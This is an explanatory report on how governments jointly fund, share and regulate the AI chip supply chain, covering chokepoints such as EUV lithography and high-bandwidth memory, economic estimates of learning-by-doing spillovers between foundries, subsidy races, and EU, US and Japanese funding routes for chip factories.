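# How several governments jointly fund, share and regulate AI chips and computing power

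## What governments fund, share and regulate together in the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is the sequence of industries that turn minerals, designs and electricity into compute. Compute means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need so much compute that only a few companies can pay for it.

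No country has the whole AI supply chain within its borders. An American company may design an AI chip, a Taiwanese factory may print its circuits with a Dutch machine, and a Korean firm may supply its memory. A government that wants more chips, or more say over who gets them, therefore has to deal with other governments. Some governments now share the cost of factories, share computing capacity or apply common rules.

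### From raw material to rented computing time

Chipmaking starts with quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers then slice the silicon into thin discs. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. The supply chain also uses small amounts of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which go into power electronics, optical links and the magnets of precision machinery. China refines nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its rare earths, and it has required licences to export gallium and germanium since 2023. Refining is therefore a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

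Most AI chips are designed by fabless firms, which pay other companies to make them. Nvidia, the largest, accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of the number of chips shipped to fall to 33.1% in 2027, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026), though that measure counts small and large chips equally. Buyers have some choice of designer but less choice of design software, because two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of the tools for advanced chips.

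Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit's pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines for it. This is the narrowest chokepoint in the chain, but the Netherlands does not control it alone, because ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes its light sources in San Diego. The other tools of a chip factory, for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material, come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

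The machines are installed in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea followed with 5.9%, China's SMIC with 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9% and the American firm GlobalFoundries with 3.2%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which used the same data.

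Those shares cover chips of every generation, including old ones for cars and televisions, so they probably understate how much AI depends on TSMC. The company makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies rivals such as Google and AMD, so customers who switch to them from Nvidia usually still get chips made in TSMC's fabs. Heavy Chinese investment in older generations has not changed this. The three largest Chinese foundries together held 8.5% of the market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to TrendForce figures in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

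TSMC is slowly expanding outside Taiwan. It is building or starting up fabs in Taiwan, the United States, Japan and Germany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. The City of Phoenix says that once TSMC completes the fabs it has announced, around 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres (the label for the newest generation) and beyond will be in Arizona. Most of the rest will presumably be in Taiwan.

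An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, and placing the stack close to the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. SK Hynix of South Korea held 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), which add up to 101%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported a Bernstein estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from such memory in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, though Bernstein inferred both figures from regional export statistics. The order matters little to governments because both firms are Korean, so the chokepoint remains in South Korea.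 The Chinese producer CXMT held 9% of the wider DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a shared layer of silicon. Packaging capacity, rather than wafer output, currently limits the supply of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026). A country that attracts a fab can therefore still depend on other countries for finished chips, as the United States has. TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona would for the first time allow its American customers to have their chips both made and packaged in the United States.

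Assemblers then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn do much of this work, but customers can move orders between assemblers, so this stage is not a chokepoint. For example, Canada-based Celestica is the main outside assembler of Google's racks, and Taiwanese firms take the orders it lacks the capacity to fill, according to DIGITIMES analysts quoted by UDN.

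The racks end up in data centres, and most users rent their capacity as a cloud service. Amazon held 26% of the market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). According to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), China's Alibaba held 4%, the same as Oracle, and two AI developers, SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic, entered the top ten as sellers of capacity. AI makes up only about a third of that market, so chip ownership is a better guide to who holds AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but cautioned that its data do not capture every owner.

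Cloud capacity is more of a chokepoint for foreign governments than for start-ups. A start-up can switch from Amazon to Microsoft after a dispute, but a foreign government in a dispute with the United States has a harder time finding another provider, because all five owners are American companies subject to American law.

### Three kinds of joint action

Governments act together on this chain in three ways. In joint finance, states share a cost. The EU's Chips Joint Undertaking is an example: the Union, participating states and industry pay together for pilot lines, small production lines on which companies and research institutes test new ways of making chips. (A joint undertaking is the EU legal body for such common funding.)

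Under shared access, several states use the same capacity. A European joint undertaking and a group of countries own LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and divide its computing time according to what each paid. The planned AI gigafactories, very large AI data centres from which the EU and its member states are to buy computing time, would do this on a larger scale. One project can combine joint finance with shared access, as LUMI does, but the two are worth distinguishing because a state can help pay for a fab without gaining any right to its chips.

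Governments regulate jointly by applying rules they have agreed on. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties in all 27 member states. Governments don't need to own any computing power to apply a compute threshold like this.

How binding a joint action is depends on its legal form. A treaty or an EU regulation binds the states under it, and a court can rule on a breach. A political declaration records what governments intend, and a signatory can change its mind without breaking the law. One example is the declaration behind Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. A commercial contract binds only its parties, which are often companies, to its terms. The kind of action does not determine its legal form. Many states coordinate export controls (rules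 that require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may leave a country) through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is a political commitment. These controls become legally binding when each member writes them into its own law.

News reports often confuse these forms, and the confusion does the most harm in coverage of chip investment. The United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% in return for an expected $250 billion of Taiwanese investment. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, raising its total there to $265 billion, but it gave no timetable and said market demand would set the pace of construction. Tom's Hardware observed that such a pledge satisfies the trade deal without committing capital to a schedule. The tariff cut is therefore an act of government, but the fabs depend on a company's announcement, which is even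 weaker than a contract.

### Public money beside private spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). At the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) still put the four companies' guidance at $720–740 billion, after Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount because outside suppliers were late with data-centre capacity. Most of the money goes on chips and server sites, but some goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

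At $725 billion a year, the four firms spend about $2 billion a day. The table converts the cost of a fab and of a data centre into days of that spending. The fab is a module that starts roughly 20,000 wafers a month. Data centres are harder to price because analysts differ over what to count and which generation of chips to assume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives different costs per gigawatt for the servers alone and for the whole site with its cooling. Bernstein and Nvidia disagree more widely, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was pricing future chips. Foxconn's estimate, in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, assumes Nvidia's 2026 systems.

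| Item | Estimated cost | Days of the four firms' spending |
|---|---|---|
| One 2-nanometre fab module (Tom's Hardware) | $25–35 billion | 13–18 |
| One gigawatt, whole site (Epoch AI) | about $30 billion | 15 |
| One gigawatt, Bernstein (Investing.com) | about $35 billion | 18 |
| One gigawatt, servers alone (Epoch AI) | $44 billion | 22 |
| One gigawatt, Foxconn (Digital Citizen) | up to $47 billion | 24 |
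| One gigawatt, Nvidia (Investing.com) | $50–60 billion | 25–30 |

Public programmes are small by comparison. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law on chip subsidies, created a tax credit and set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives over several years. The four firms spend $39 billion in 20 days, and TSMC alone expects to invest $60–64 billion in 2026.

A larger budget would only partly solve the problem, because a government that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying equipment. Epoch AI estimated the total cost of a one-gigawatt American data centre at $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The cost rises to about $13 billion a year if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

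A public buyer also has to wait for supply. TSMC's most advanced lines are full and packaging capacity is short, so suppliers favour customers who order in bulk and years ahead. A DIGITIMES analyst in UDN's report attributed Google's lead over its cloud rivals to ordering enough to reserve Taiwanese fabrication, packaging and substrates in advance. A public buyer equipping one site orders too little to do this. While supply is fixed, extra money can simply push up prices. Microsoft has already attributed $25 billion of its capital budget to higher memory prices, as much as the lower cost estimate for an entire fab module.

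Governments seldom pay for a whole fab, but a grant that covers part of the cost can still decide where a company builds. It may also help producers gain experience, and their unit costs tend to fall as their cumulative output grows, which economists call learning-by-doing. Private funding may also not last. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If investors put in less, the same public budgets will make up a larger share of the funding.

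At present budgets, the gap is too large for governments to match the private build-out, even when several pool their money. It limits joint regulation much less, because a government's power to refuse a licence does not depend on its budget. The Dutch government has never spent sums like these on chips, yet companies need its permission to export extreme ultraviolet machines from the Netherlands to countries outside the European Union.

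## How one country's chip subsidies help and hurt other countries

When a government subsidises a chip factory, foreign companies may be able to buy chips more cheaply, but foreign foundries may lose orders to the subsidised plant. Those foundries may also learn from it, because engineers, customers and toolmakers spread knowledge about making chips. Economists call these effects cross-border spillovers, which are benefits or costs that activity in one country brings to firms or buyers in another and that no one puts a price on.

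The case for joint funding depends partly on the size of these effects on other countries. If most of a subsidy's benefit stays at home, each government has enough reason to pay for its own factories. If much of the benefit goes abroad, governments that act alone may spend too little, and all of them could gain by sharing the cost. If subsidies mainly move orders from one country to another, governments that act alone may spend too much.

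### How experience lowers the cost of a chip

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed estimates for foundries. This working paper was revised in February 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Its analysis starts from learning-by-doing.

In the model, a foundry's unit cost depends on wages, on the complexity of the chip and on fixed differences between countries, technologies and quarters. With all of that held constant, cost varies with H^γ, where H is the foundry's experience and γ (gamma) is a negative number that sets how fast experience lowers cost. Experience is a weighted count of wafers:

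H = 1 + own output of the technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other producers' output of the technology

A technology here means one combination of wafer size and line width, roughly a chip generation. Each output is the running total up to the previous quarter. The 1 keeps the cost finite for a newcomer with no output.

A foundry's own output of the technology counts in full. The weight α (alpha) measures how much the foundry learns from its other generations. TSMC, for example, told investors that it expected its 7-nanometre process to benefit greatly from its 10-nanometre one, according to *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from the same project. The weight μ (mu) measures the cross-border spillover. A foundry learns nothing from foreign production if μ is zero,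 and as much from a foreign wafer as from one of its own if μ is one.

When experience doubles, cost changes by a factor of 2^γ, so the learning rate, the share by which cost falls, is 1 − 2^γ. With γ at −0.364, 2^γ is 0.777 and the learning rate is 22.3%. The same amount of added experience therefore cuts cost far more early on than later. If a foundry learns only from its own output of one technology, its cost falls by 22% as it goes from 1 million wafers to 2 million, but by only about 3% as it goes from 10 million to 11 million.

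### What foundry prices show

Foundries don't publish their unit costs, so Goldberg and colleagues inferred them from prices. The Global Semiconductor Alliance, an association of fabless firms, asks its members every quarter what they paid for wafers and which country the foundry was in. The economists used 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, which cover about a fifth of the wafers that fabless firms bought worldwide. Taiwan made 56% of them, China 10%, Singapore 8% and the United States 7%. The data exclude memory chips.

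They first estimated how readily buyers switch foundries when prices change, because a foundry whose customers switch easily can add only a small markup. They then removed the markup from each price. Because a foundry may sell cheaply at first to gain experience, they assumed that little learning remained at the end of the period and worked backwards from there. Finally, they fitted the cost equation to 1,847 observations, each covering one country, one technology and one quarter.

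The evidence for cross-border learning comes from latecomers' prices. When Chinese foundries began to sell 90-nanometre chips, they charged less than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan had, and their prices then fell more slowly. In the 50–89 nanometre range, every country that followed Taiwan and Japan also entered at a lower price. Goldberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that latecomers had learned from producers abroad, so they started with low costs and had less left to learn.

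A low entry price may have causes other than inherited experience. The estimates account for wages and chip complexity, and they remove the effect of any subsidy that stays constant over the years by treating it as a fixed difference between countries. However, a government might support a foundry only in its first years, which would produce the same pattern. The economists can't rule this out for China, though they point out that the pattern is not specific to China.

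The table compares the learning rates in the 2026 paper with those in the October 2025 slides. Each row allows for one more source of learning than the row above, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Sources of learning allowed | February 2026 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% (3.6–5.4%) | 10% (8–11%) |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% (6.3–18.1%) | 12% (8–15%) |
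| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% (16.4–27.9%) | 44% (21–60%) |

The rates rise down each column because of how the latecomers' experience is counted. Suppose a latecomer's own output grows from 0.1 million to 1 million wafers while its price falls only a little. If only its own output counts, its experience has doubled more than three times, so learning looks slow. If it also gains 14% of the experience from 9 million foreign wafers, its total experience has grown by only two-thirds, so the same fall in price implies much faster learning.

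The gap between the two editions in the last row has a different cause, probably the revised estimates of demand. A foundry that raises its price by 1% relative to others of the same generation loses about 6% of its sales in the slides and about 16% in the 2026 paper. For a foundry with a small market share, this lowers the implied markup from about 19% of unit cost to about 6%. The economists estimate cost by subtracting the markup from the price, so every cost estimate changed too. They also rebuilt the index that adjusts for complexity and altered the formula for how foundries price future learning. The 2026 estimate is the better one to use, because the slides were labelled preliminary and their range of 21–60% included the later figure. It also stays between 22.1% and 22.9% when the economists assume other forms of competition.

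If a foundry has made 1 million wafers of a technology and foundries abroad have made 9 million, the spillover from foreign production lowers its cost by about 25%. This calculation uses the last row of the 2026 estimates, where γ is −0.364 and μ is 0.138, and leaves out the foundry's other technologies. The foundry's experience is equivalent to 1 + 0.138 × 9 = 2.24 million of its own wafers, so its cost is 2.24^−0.364 = 0.75 times what it would be without the spillover.

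The slides give almost the same answer. With γ at −0.83 and μ at 0.05, experience is equivalent to 1.45 million wafers and cost is about 27% lower. The slides combine faster learning with a weaker spillover, and these differences nearly cancel in this example. Despite this agreement, the size of the saving is uncertain because μ is hard to estimate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval in the 2026 paper runs from about 0.02 to 0.25, so with γ unchanged, the saving in the example could be anywhere from 7% to 35%.

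The 22% learning rate applies when a foundry's total experience doubles, including what it has picked up from abroad. If the foundry in the example doubles only its own output, from 1 million wafers to 2 million, its cost falls by about 13%.

Older studies of memory chips support the general finding. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory between 1974 and 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. The 2026 foundry estimates put that ratio at seven, so spillovers per wafer may be weaker for foundry chips than they were for early memory. Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge spilled over as much between firms in different countries as between firms in the same country. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by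 Doing and Spillovers*, reached a similar result for EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data without power. Firms learned mainly from their own production, and it mattered little whether outside knowledge came from domestic or foreign rivals. If that still holds, a government can't expect the knowledge gained at a subsidised plant to stay in the country.

### Who gains and who loses abroad

Foreign buyers benefit most clearly. A subsidy on each wafer lowers the foundry's price, which brings in more orders. The extra output lowers the foundry's costs in later quarters, so part of the price cut can outlast the subsidy. Most buyers are outside the producing countries. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) reports that American firms provide around half of foundries' revenue, while the United States has less than a tenth of specialised foundry capacity.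 East Asian subsidies have therefore probably lowered costs for American chip designers. The gain shrinks if the subsidised foundry becomes dominant enough to raise its markup, or if the subsidy moves production to a plant with higher costs.

Foreign foundries lose sales to a subsidised competitor, which Goldberg and colleagues call market stealing, but they also learn from its extra output. The 2026 estimates imply that if output abroad rises by 100 wafers, a rival gains roughly as much experience as it would from making 14 more wafers itself. If the rival loses sales of more than about 14 wafers as a result, it ends up with less experience than it would otherwise have had, and it also loses the profit on those sales.

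Whether it loses that many depends on how easily buyers switch, and the estimate of this more than doubled between the 2025 and 2026 editions. At the 2026 value, a foundry with a 1% price advantage sells roughly 16% more relative to a rival of the same generation, so close competitors of a subsidised plant could lose a lot of business, though they would lose much less at the 2025 value. The world can still gain when foreign foundries lose, if prices fall enough for buyers everywhere.

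Subsidies also affect how concentrated the industry becomes. When experience with one generation of chips helps a foundry make the next, whoever is already ahead has an advantage. Miao found that more than 90% of foundries' upgrades moved them forward by a single generation, so those that fall behind rarely catch up by skipping generations. Prices drop quickly after a new generation launches, but the cost of building a fab for it stays about the same, so latecomers earn little. By 2023 only TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC were still pursuing the most advanced generations.

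A subsidy to the leading foundry would add to that concentration and make every buyer depend more on one company and one place. Subsidizing a follower spreads production out, but Miao's model suggests that it does little for a firm that is far behind. A subsidy is therefore most likely to change the outcome for firms already close to the leader.

### Free-riding and the risk that trade stops

A foundry that expects to learn from its own output has a reason to charge less today, because extra sales will lower its costs later. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, described doing this as a manager at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s, when his division cut prices every quarter whether or not the market demanded it. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that if foundries ignored future learning, Taiwanese prices would be about 9% higher and Japanese prices about 2% higher. But when μ is above zero, a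 foundry also learns from foreign output without giving up profit, so it cuts prices less than it would if all its learning came from its own plants.

Governments have a similar incentive to wait for another government to pay for chip subsidies. Suppose a subsidy costs $10 billion and is worth $7 billion to the country that pays for it and $5 billion to everyone else. The world would gain $2 billion, but the paying country would lose $3 billion, so a government that counts only its own benefit won't pay.

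The incentive is much stronger for some countries than for others. If all output of a technology so far is divided between countries in the same way as the wafers in the price survey, and other technologies are again left out, the 2026 estimates imply that foreign experience lowers costs by about 32% for American foundries and about 4% for Taiwanese ones. The United States would learn much from production in Taiwan without paying for it, while Taiwan would learn little from production elsewhere. An agreement to share costs in proportion to learning would require the followers to pay the most, and they already get the benefit free.

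Miao's model adds the risk that trade stops, which gives governments a reason to pay subsidies anyway. Foundries first invest in research to move up one generation, and followers can do this more cheaply than the leader because they learn from it. Foundries that have the technology then decide where to build capacity and how much, before they know whether trade will continue. Any plant can supply any market if trade continues, but only its own location if trade stops.

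Miao then calculated which American subsidy for new capacity would be best for American consumers after subtracting the cost to taxpayers. The calculation excludes foundries' profits because the leading foundries are foreign. The table gives the results with technology held fixed and with firms free to innovate.

| Case | Risk that trade stops | Best US subsidy | Gain for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
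| Fixed technology, two leading foundries | 20% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| Fixed technology, one leading foundry | 20% | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| Firms innovate | 20% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Firms innovate | 35% | 25% | 6% |

The best subsidy is larger when trade is more likely to stop. While trade continues, a new American plant lowers chip prices everywhere, so American taxpayers pay for a gain they share with the world. If trade stops, only American buyers can buy the plant's chips. A government that expects a stoppage therefore has less reason to rely on plants that other countries subsidize.

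The 25% in the last row matches the CHIPS and Science Act's tax credit, but this does not show that Congress chose the right rate, because nobody has measured the risk at 35%. Miao's baseline risk of 20%, which is based on research into disasters and geopolitical tension, supports a lower subsidy. The learning estimate is also imprecise. Followers pay an estimated 22% of the leader's cost for a unit of research effort, but the confidence interval runs from 7% to 92%, so their discount could be steep or very small.

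Other countries can also gain from an American subsidy. In Miao's model, with a 20% risk that trade stops and a 25% subsidy, consumers elsewhere are 4.6% better off on average, mostly because foundries innovate faster and use the new technology in all their plants. If trade does stop, these consumers are worse off than they would have been without the subsidy, because some of the capacity that would have served them has moved. They could also lose on average if building in the United States were much more expensive than building elsewhere, but Miao put the difference at 7.5%, which is small enough for them to gain. The baseline assumes that no other government offers subsidies, which has not been true for some years.

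### When governments compete with subsidies

In a subsidy race, governments raise their support because other governments do. This wastes money most simply when the subsidies cancel out. If two countries give the same help to rival foundries, neither foundry takes orders from the other, and both governments have less money. Some of the money reaches buyers as lower prices, but many of those buyers are in countries that paid nothing. The loss is greater if the race keeps inefficient plants open.

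A subsidy race can also raise world output. The first million wafers lower a foundry's costs much more than the eleventh million, so buyers may get a better deal from several moderately experienced foundries than from one very experienced foundry that charges a high markup. If the foundries also learn from each other, each country's subsidy lowers costs in the others. Goldberg and colleagues say that competition could then become a "race to the top", but they had not shown this as of February 2026, when they were still simulating a subsidy contest between two countries and had no results to report. Their 2025 slides suggested both that spillovers lead governments to overuse subsidies and that one country's subsidies could make another's more valuable.

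Countries may enter such a race with more similar subsidies than the political argument suggests. The same model estimates production subsidies as any cost advantage that wages, complexity and learning don't explain. Between 2004 and 2019, China's unexplained advantage over Taiwan was 6.3%, close to Japan's 6.8% and South Korea's 6.6%, while that of the United States was 4.3%. However, these estimates also include the effects of anything else the model leaves out, and they have changed considerably. Europe's advantage was the second largest in the slides but the second smallest in the 2026 paper.

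Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, show that uncoordinated subsidies can leave both countries better off under certain conditions. In their model, two countries each subsidize research by one firm, and the country with the consumers can also tax imports. The goods have network effects, so each becomes more valuable as more people use it. Buyers ignore the value they create for other users and therefore buy too little, which subsidies can correct.

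Both countries gain only if network effects are strong and the two goods are weak substitutes or complements. If the goods compete more closely, the exporting country loses. If network effects are also weak, the two countries together lose. These conditions fit countries that support different parts of the chain better than they fit two foundries making the same generation of chip, because buyers switch readily between such foundries. Korean support for high-bandwidth memory and Taiwanese support for AI processors, for example, could help each other. A shared gain is also less likely when research lowers production costs than when it improves the product, and learning in a fab mostly lowers costs. Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers to illustrate the possibilities and did not fit them to the chip industry.

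In the same model, when one country raises its subsidy, the other's best response is to raise its own. This could explain why American, European and Chinese programmes followed one another so closely. The programmes may still not have benefited these countries, because both countries in a subsidy race can end up worse off than if neither had offered subsidies, even when each responds in its own best interest.

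*Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares how governments compete with tariffs alone and with both tariffs and subsidies, across seven economies and 44 industries. With tariffs alone, the average tariff settles at 42%. When governments can also subsidise industries, it settles at 35%, and the world is better off. A government that can support a growing industry directly has less need to protect it with a tariff. Because the comparison is with a tariff war, it does not show that a subsidy race is better than free trade.

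The same study models cooperation as the choices of a planner who wants to raise average real income across countries. This planner would set tariffs close to zero and give large subsidies to industries whose costs fall as they grow. Every major economy except India would gain more from this than from cooperation on tariffs alone. If the chip industry has large economies of scale that firms do not take into account, governments would therefore do better to agree on which industries to support and by how much than to ban chip subsidies. They have so far attempted such agreements only in limited ways.

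In *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues also make a case for coordination. They found that learning multiplies the effect of a national subsidy, while competition between countries for buyers such as Nvidia weakens that effect.

### Do spillovers justify joint funding?

The argument for joint funding is that each government spends too little on subsidies because part of the benefit goes to foreign producers and buyers, and that a common fund would correct this. For the argument to hold, μ must be large, and the spillover must come from production that governments would pay for, reach the countries that contribute, and outweigh the sales that their own foundries lose.

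Production may not be the source of the spillover. If ASML sold every foundry a better machine for one generation of chip technology, costs would fall in all countries while world output of that generation rose. The estimated spillover, μ, would then increase even if no foundry had learned from another. The model controls for improvements that affect all technologies equally in a given quarter, but not for those that help one generation more than others. Goldberg and colleagues accept that their spillover estimate may include the effect of better tools.

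If tools explain much of the effect, a common fund should pay for research on tools before it pays for fabs. Chipmakers have funded such research themselves. During the 2010s, Intel, Samsung and TSMC together held a 25% stake in ASML and helped fund its research on extreme ultraviolet light, according to the slides by Goldberg and colleagues. Intel's competitors could also buy the resulting machines. Private firms can thus sometimes overcome free-riding without a government, at least when they are few and all need the same supplier.

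Chip production and toolmaking are hard to separate in practice because foundries help develop the machines. In an example from the slides, TSMC works with ASML to prepare a machine for the next generation, and ASML later uses what it learned when it works with SMIC. A subsidy that increased TSMC's output could therefore help SMIC through ASML. The example supports the idea of a spillover from production, but also shows that the benefit can go to a country that the paying governments did not mean to help.

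The survey also records each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as a single producer. GlobalFoundries has plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore. When it moves a process between them, the data show one country learning from another's output, even though the knowledge stayed within the company. A government that hopes its national foundry will learn from a rival might instead have to attract the rival's plant, which is closer to what Germany and Japan have done with TSMC. Irwin and Klenow could tell firms apart and still found spillovers between them, but they studied memory chips more than thirty years ago.

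Firms or their governments can also withhold technology, as the United States and its allies now do with China. Goldberg and colleagues found that no country other than the United States had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which came through investment, licences and joint research that foreign firms and governments chose to allow. When they refuse, the spillover shrinks and foreign foundries are left mainly with the lost sales. Past estimates of μ describe a period when knowledge moved fairly freely, so they may be too high for countries that have since lost access.

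Joint funding could help here if governments required subsidised projects to license their results to firms in every contributing country, or to train those firms' engineers. However, even willing firms cannot pass on everything. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers developed the process, and that a firm loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. They also found that costs fall because of deliberate work to improve yields (the share of chips that are usable), not simply because volume grows. A subsidy that rewards only volume may therefore produce less learning than the model predicts.

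The case is stronger for shared research than for shared fabs. Irwin and Klenow (1996) argued in *Sematech*, an assessment of the American chipmakers' research consortium of that name, that spillovers may justify government support for research on manufacturing technology. A research consortium or a pilot line can give all its members the results without taking customers from any of them. A jointly funded commercial fab competes with the members' own foundries, and the 2026 estimates of how easily buyers switch suggest that it could take a good deal of their business.

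These estimates don't cover AI chips directly. The price survey ends in 2019 and excludes memory, including high-bandwidth memory. It covers wafers but not packaging, which now limits supply. TSMC's lead has also grown since 2019. Its rivals can still learn much from it, but it can learn less from them as its share of output grows.

A common fund for fabs also gives its members little protection if trade stops, which is when they would need the chips most. In Miao's model, a plant then supplies only the place where it is located. A country that had helped pay for a fab abroad would have had lower prices until then, but to receive any chips afterwards it would need a right to some of the output and a host government willing to honour that right.

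## How several governments pay for chip factories

Governments share the cost of chip research more readily than the cost of chip factories. When several states support production, each usually pays for the factories in its own country, under jointly agreed rules. France and Italy own 27.5% of STMicroelectronics through a joint holding company, yet each gives the company separate grants for the factories in its own country.

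The table compares the main ways in which public money, or investment that governments have negotiated, reaches chip production.

| Route | Who pays | Who owns the plant | Who has priority in a shortage | What happens if targets are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Joint Undertaking | EU, participating states and industry | Research institutes that host the pilot lines | Nobody, as the lines make few chips | Funders can cut the grant |
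| National aid under the EU Chips Act | The state where the plant stands | The company | Critical sectors across the EU, once governments declare a crisis | No general penalty for low output |
| Important projects of common European interest | Each state pays its own participants | The participants | No general right | Participants return some aid if profits are unexpectedly high, but not for low output |
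| US CHIPS Act grants | United States | The company | The US government can use its general defence-priority powers | Later instalments can be withheld |
| Japanese grants for fabs | Japan | The company | Japan can ask for more output | Japan can reclaim aid if production stops early |
| Investment pledges in US trade deals | Foreign companies or state lenders | Companies or US-controlled investment vehicles | No published right | The United States can raise tariffs |

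### Common rules and national money in the EU

The European Chips Act, an EU regulation in force since September 2023, covers research, subsidised factories and responses to shortages. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, calculated in 2025 that the European Commission managed about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion expected under the Act by 2030. Member states and companies were to supply the rest.

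Much of the shared money goes through the Chips Joint Undertaking, which has set up five pilot lines at research institutes such as imec in Belgium. Few of the lines' results have reached commercial factories so far. SEMI, a trade association for the chip supply chain, complains that companies must still pay to adapt the lines' technology to their own equipment, according to *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review for the European Parliament.

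Companies also object to limits on how they use the results of publicly funded research. ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), a position paper from the European chipmakers' association, asks the EU to relax restrictions on moving research results between branches of the same company. These restrictions can keep publicly funded knowledge in Europe, but they make the programme less attractive to companies with fabs on several continents.

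In the EU, subsidies for chip factories depend on national budgets. EU law generally forbids subsidies that distort competition, so a government needs the European Commission's approval to support a factory. The Commission checks that the factory is the first of its kind in Europe, that the company would not invest without aid, and that the grant is no larger than the funding gap, which is the smallest sum that would attract the investment.

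By July 2026 the Commission had taken 18 such decisions, which together allowed about €14.9 billion of aid, according to figures in the European Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*. The Commission found that three of the companies building the four newest plants, including the American firms Vishay and KLA, would not have invested in the EU without aid. The fourth, KETEK, a Munich company that received €17.9 million, would not have invested at all. About 97% of the €659 million therefore probably influenced where companies built rather than whether they built.

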